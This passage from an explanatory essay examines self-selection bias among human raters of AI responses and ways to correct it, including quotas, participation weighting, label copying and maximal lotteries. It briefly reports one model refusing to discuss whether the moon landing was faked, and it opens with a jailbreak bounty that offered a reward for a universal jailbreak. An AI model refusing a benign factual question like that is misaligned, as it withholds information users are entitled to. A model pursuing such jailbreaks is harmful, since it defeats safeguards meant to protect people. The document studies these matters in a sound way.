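Some bounties cover how a model behaves as well as the security of the software around it. Anthropic's jailbreaking programme, in which a Claude model graded the applicants, offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that could get a protected version of Claude to answer every one of ten forbidden questions. Someone who noticed that Claude repeated a stereotype about their country would have found a real fault outside the programme's scope.

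The eligibility rules narrowed the group further. Only 183 of the people Anthropic invited actively took part. Participants had to join before they could test the protected model, so the programme could include few of the incidental hunters who make up most of Google's bounty participants. An ordinary user who accidentally found a jailbreak while asking Claude about chemistry homework could not have claimed the reward.

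## Ways to correct for self-selection

A developer can try to correct for self-selection before recruiting people, when giving them tasks, after collecting their answers, or when combining those answers into a decision. Later corrections are usually cheaper because they need no new participants, but they work only if the developer knows how participants differ from the people who didn't take part.

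### Changing the invitation

A neutral task description, like the plain version of the prison advert, leaves out details that attract or repel particular people. For example, a developer could ask people to "compare pairs of written answers". Asking them to "help make AI safe" might mainly attract people who already worry about AI.

Raters still need a warning about upsetting content before they agree to read it, even though warnings make self-selection harder to measure.

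Pay can bring in people with little interest in the subject, as $2 did in the bird-watching survey, but it did not do so reliably in other surveys. In Anthropic's red-teaming, a few fast workers supplied most of the data. A fixed fee for a fixed number of tasks would prevent this. The evidence on wording and pay comes mostly from surveys and student newspapers, so the effect of either on AI raters is uncertain.

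Quotas directly control the make-up of the pool, but only for traits the organiser can measure. HUMAINE set them for age, ethnicity and politics. In the earlier borderline-question example, a quota of half enthusiasts and half cautious people would have given the correct figure of 47.5% for the direct answer, but a quota of half men and half women would have changed nothing if enthusiasm was equally common in both. A developer who suspects that attitudes to AI affect who joins could ask applicants about those attitudes and set quotas on the answers. To set them, the developer would need a reliable survey of how common each attitude is in the target population.

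### Anthropic's public constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the American public to write a constitution. In constitutional AI, a constitution is the list of principles that guides a model's judgements.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not set quotas for race because they relied on the company's records. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data even though they had tried to explain the subject.

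The researchers expected the filter to cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter may have excluded many of the other 42%. The final sample could match the country's ages and incomes and still underrepresent people who had paid no attention to AI, many of whom will be affected by it.

Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything a constitution could not change. Writing a statement was optional, so those who did were a self-selected part of a carefully recruited sample.

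To choose among the statements, the researchers used software that divided participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then scored each statement by

**share of the first group who agreed × share of the second group who agreed.**

The larger group had nearly twice as many members as the smaller one. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group agreed with a statement, about 79% of participants would support it, but it would score only 0.475 and miss the cut-off of about 0.72.

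This formula does not include group size, so over-recruiting from one group would not directly give it more influence. This partly answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which describes the process as a kind of majority rule. However, a minority too small for the software to treat as a separate group can still be outvoted, and people who never joined do not belong to any group.

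Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasized objectivity more, as well as making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The two models performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and maths, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

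Across the political spectrum, the public's model matched Americans' political opinions less well than Anthropic's did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, so a model that followed their principles would not necessarily answer political questions as they would.

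These results show what happened when Anthropic changed the principles, but not how much the quotas mattered. Nobody repeated the process with a group of volunteers to see whether they would have written a different constitution.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and other entry criteria introduced selection bias.

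OpenAI selected the prompts, so participants did not choose their subjects. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each. OpenAI generated three of the four responses to express different realistic opinions about the best answer. This avoids a weakness of PRISM, where the responses were often too similar to reveal people's values, but it also means that OpenAI decided which disagreements people could express.

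A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec, which could have raised the agreement.

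LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rules to allow political content written for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted models to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed deciding whether to allow erotica for consenting adults.

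OpenAI may have had good reasons for these decisions, since participants judged single responses and did not have to consider what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. But even with a perfectly representative sample, the public's views would still have had to pass the company's review before they could affect the rules.

### Assigning tasks

When an organiser assigns the tasks, everyone can judge the same mixture of subjects, so a difference between two groups' ratings can't come from their choice of topics. The experiments that assigned trivia and forecasting questions had conflicting results on whether assigning tasks reduces accuracy.

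Assigning tasks does not change who joined the pool. If 71% of the pool are enthusiasts, enthusiasts will still make up 71% of it after the developer hands out the prompts. People can also skip assigned tasks or leave, so the developer needs to record which tasks each person turned down.

A developer could let participants write the prompts, then randomly assign the prompts and saved responses to other participants to rate. The prompts would still reflect what people want to ask, but the people who wrote them would not be the only ones rating the responses.

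### Recruiting by lived experience

Developers sometimes recruit people with personal experience of a subject, such as migrants to judge posts about immigration. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether this changes the ratings. They used Prolific to recruit 104 people in the United States and Canada, half of whom had relevant experience according to their profiles. Each person rated ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality, both for harm and for how relevant their own identity or experience felt.

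Before rating the posts, 60 of the participants did an exercise meant to bring their experiences to mind. They read a short story about a local dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants, and discussed it with a language model. The model turned the conversation into a first-person account that they could reread while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without doing the exercise.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Relevance to own experience | Harm |
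|---|---|---|
| Recruited for relevant experience | 3.38 | No significant difference |
| Recruited without it | 2.97 | No significant difference |
| Did the recall exercise | 3.35 | 3.12 |
| Did not do the exercise | 2.94 | 2.78 |

Recruiting by experience made the posts feel more relevant but did not detectably change how harmful people found them. The recall exercise raised ratings of both relevance and harm. Harm ratings rose more among people without the targeted experience (0.40 points) than among those with it (0.28). Many of the people without it drew on something the recruitment criteria had not covered, such as their social class or where they grew up.

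The lack of a recruitment effect is surprising because the researchers chose artificial posts that people with relevant experience would plausibly read differently. But two groups of 52 are too small to rule out a modest effect, and the criteria for relevant experience were crude. For posts on gender and sexuality, for example, any woman qualified. In STAR, members of the targeted group found hate speech more often than outsiders, so recruiting by experience may help when that experience matches the content more closely.

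The exercise may also have given participants the impression that they were supposed to find harm. Munir and colleagues argue against this explanation because the exercise reduced agreement among participants, while that impression should have pushed everyone the same way. This is reasonable evidence, but an impression that influenced only some participants could also have reduced agreement.

Either way, the exercise changed how people judged, not who took part. It could help a developer learn more from a small pool of participants, but it cannot show what people who stayed away think. It also lengthened the typical session from 44 to 51 minutes, which might discourage some people from taking part in future.

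### Weighting by participation probability

After collecting the ratings, a developer can give more weight to ratings from people in groups that were less likely to join. The usual weight is one divided by the person's probability of participating.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example invited 1,000 enthusiasts and 1,000 cautious people. At participation rates of 10% and 4%, 100 enthusiasts and 40 cautious people joined:

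| | Raters | Weight | Prefer the direct answer | Weighted total | Weighted number preferring the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 100 | 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 | 65 | 1,000 | 650 |
| Cautious | 40 | 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 | 12 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Everyone | 140 | – | 77 | 2,000 | 950 |

Without weights, 77 of the 140 raters (55%) prefer the direct answer. With weights, the share is 950 ÷ 2,000 = 47.5%, the same as in the population. If the developer applies these weights when training a reward model, the refusal will again score slightly higher than the direct answer.

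The correction makes the result less precise, because each cautious rater now stands for 25 people. Statisticians describe this cost with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give about the same precision:

**(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights.**

The effective sample size here is 2,000² ÷ (100 × 10² + 40 × 25²), or about 114, so the 140 paid raters give only as much precision as about 114 equally weighted ones. Weighting has removed the bias, but the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the weighted figure of 47.5% is still too uncertain to show which response the population prefers. The developer would need more raters to reduce that uncertainty.

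Weighted results quickly lose precision when a group has few raters. If only four cautious people had joined, each would have a weight of 250, and the 104 raters would give about as much precision as 15 equally weighted ones. One careless answer from a cautious rater would move the result by more than 12 points.

### When nobody measured the relevant attitude

The calculation above assumes that the developer knows who is an enthusiast. Most feedback projects instead record age, sex or country, if they record any traits. Weighting by those traits helps only to the extent that they explain the link between whether people join and how they judge responses.

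Suppose the developer knows only people's ages. Half of the population are young, and 70% of them are enthusiasts, compared with 30% of older people. As before, enthusiasts join at a rate of 10% and cautious people at 4%, whatever their age:

| | Share who join | Enthusiasts among those who join | Prefer the direct answer among those who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 8.2% | 85% | 60% |
| Older | 5.8% | 52% | 48% |

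Weighting the two age groups equally gives 54%, which removes only one of the 7.5 percentage points of bias, even though age is strongly related to enthusiasm. Giving older raters more weight cannot remove the rest, because the people who joined in both groups were unusually enthusiastic for their age.

The weighted data would also look reassuring, because the pool's age distribution would exactly match the population's and nothing in the ratings would show that the majority was wrong.

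Some methods estimate participation probabilities from the ratings themselves. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) estimates each worker's chance of answering from which workers labelled which items, then gives less weight to labels that were more likely to appear. In simulations, this made majority votes more accurate when the more active workers made more errors than others, and less accurate when they made fewer.

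In two of the four real datasets that Ueda and colleagues tested, busier workers tended to be less accurate. With two labels per item, weighting raised accuracy from 77% to 81% in one of these datasets and from 79% to 83% in the other. In the remaining two, weighting changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Ueda and colleagues note that a developer usually can't tell in advance which situation applies, because that requires knowing the right answers.

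On questions of value, weighting could still stop a few prolific raters from dominating, but the less active raters may not be more typical of the population. There is also no data to weight for people who never labelled anything.

### Copying labels from underrepresented groups

A simpler way to apply weights is to copy some of the labels. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, divide each group's share of the population by its share of the pool, then scale the results and round them to whole numbers. Each label appears in the training data that many times. In the running example, the developer would include each enthusiast's rating twice and each cautious person's five times, which makes 200 ratings from each group.

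The researchers tested the method on 3,000 real tweets that people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech, using a simulated population split equally between more and less sensitive raters. The more sensitive raters' chance of objecting to a tweet was 5 to 30 percentage points above the original rate, and the less sensitive raters' chance was the same amount below it.

They trained a small text classifier on a balanced pool, with six sensitive and six less sensitive raters per tweet, and on two pools with too few sensitive raters. One of these had six less sensitive raters and three sensitive ones per tweet. To correct it, they used each sensitive rater's label twice.

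For offensive language, the correction worked about as well as training on the balanced pool, measured by how close the classifier's predicted probabilities were to the share of people who had originally objected to each tweet. Without the correction, the error grew as the two groups became more different. But a standard measure of accuracy on yes-or-no decisions hardly changed. If 90% of the population would object to a tweet and 80% of a biased pool does, the decision is the same. A developer who checked only those decisions could miss the bias until it affected a question on which opinion was closely divided.

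For hate speech, copying did not improve results overall, perhaps because only about one label in six was positive. It seemed to help with the most disputed tweets, where 40–60% of the original raters had objected.

This was a favourable test, because the simulated raters differed only by group and the researchers knew everyone's group. Eckman and colleagues say that in practice, weighting will reduce bias only if the measured characteristics are related to the labels. Copying labels also adds no new opinions. The corrected pool had 12 labels per tweet but still only nine raters, and its effective sample size was (6 × 1 + 3 × 2)² ÷ (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 8.

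*PLURAL* avoids recruiting raters by starting from social surveys with nationally representative samples. It takes 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and uses language models to turn their answers into about 500,000 artificial comparisons, each with a question, a response that fits the person's stated values and one that doesn't. Training a small model on one country's comparisons brought it closer to that country's values, as measured by a separate study, with up to 27.7% less error than other methods.

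These surveys probably reach many people who would never join a rating website. But none of the people surveyed saw the chatbot responses they supposedly preferred. Instead, a language model predicted how views such as their opinion of obedience in children would affect the advice they wanted from a chatbot. The data also leaves out people who refused the original survey.

### Maximal lotteries

When groups disagree, the developer also has to choose how to combine their preferences. Suppose three equally large groups rank three chatbots:

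| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

If two-thirds of people prefer chatbot A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, the group's preferences form a cycle. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this can happen even if every rater is consistent. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent the cycle because it gives each chatbot a single score, and A can't score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

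A maximal lottery instead picks a chatbot at random, with probabilities set so that, on average, no rival would get more than half the votes against the chatbot picked. Here each chatbot has a one-third chance. Against B, for example, A gets 67% of the votes, B ties with itself at 50%, and C gets 33%, which averages 50%. If one chatbot beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it.

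*Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to votes from Arena. The lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the strongest model overall but did much worse with people who wrote in some languages. For the pairs of models that divided the language groups most, two randomly chosen groups preferred different models 42–47% of the time.

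They therefore developed "robust" lotteries, which aim for the best worst-case result if the groups' true shares differ from their shares of the votes. The developer sets how large that difference might be. With the strongest protection, the lottery spread its choices across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rate of the worst-served language groups, with a modest loss for the best-served groups. The researchers found a similar pattern among ethnic groups in HUMAINE's data.

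As in PRISM, the language groups may have differed in the questions they asked rather than in their tastes. Either way, the results give a developer a reason to offer several models. Choosing a single chatbot's behaviour by lottery would be harder to defend, because the chatbot might tell one person a drug dose and refuse to tell another who asked the same question.

Robust lotteries can protect a group that has too few votes, but only if the data identify that group and include some of its votes. With only two options, an ordinary maximal lottery picks the one with more votes. In the running example, it would pick the direct answer, which most of the population opposes.

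No other voting rule could do better with the same votes. A second population, in which 55% of people prefer the direct answer and everyone is equally likely to join, could produce the same 77 votes for the direct answer and 63 for the refusal. Any rule that uses only those votes must give the same result for both populations, even though most people in the first prefer the refusal. To tell the populations apart, the developer needs information beyond the votes, such as each group's participation rate or the answers of a random sample of people who at first declined.
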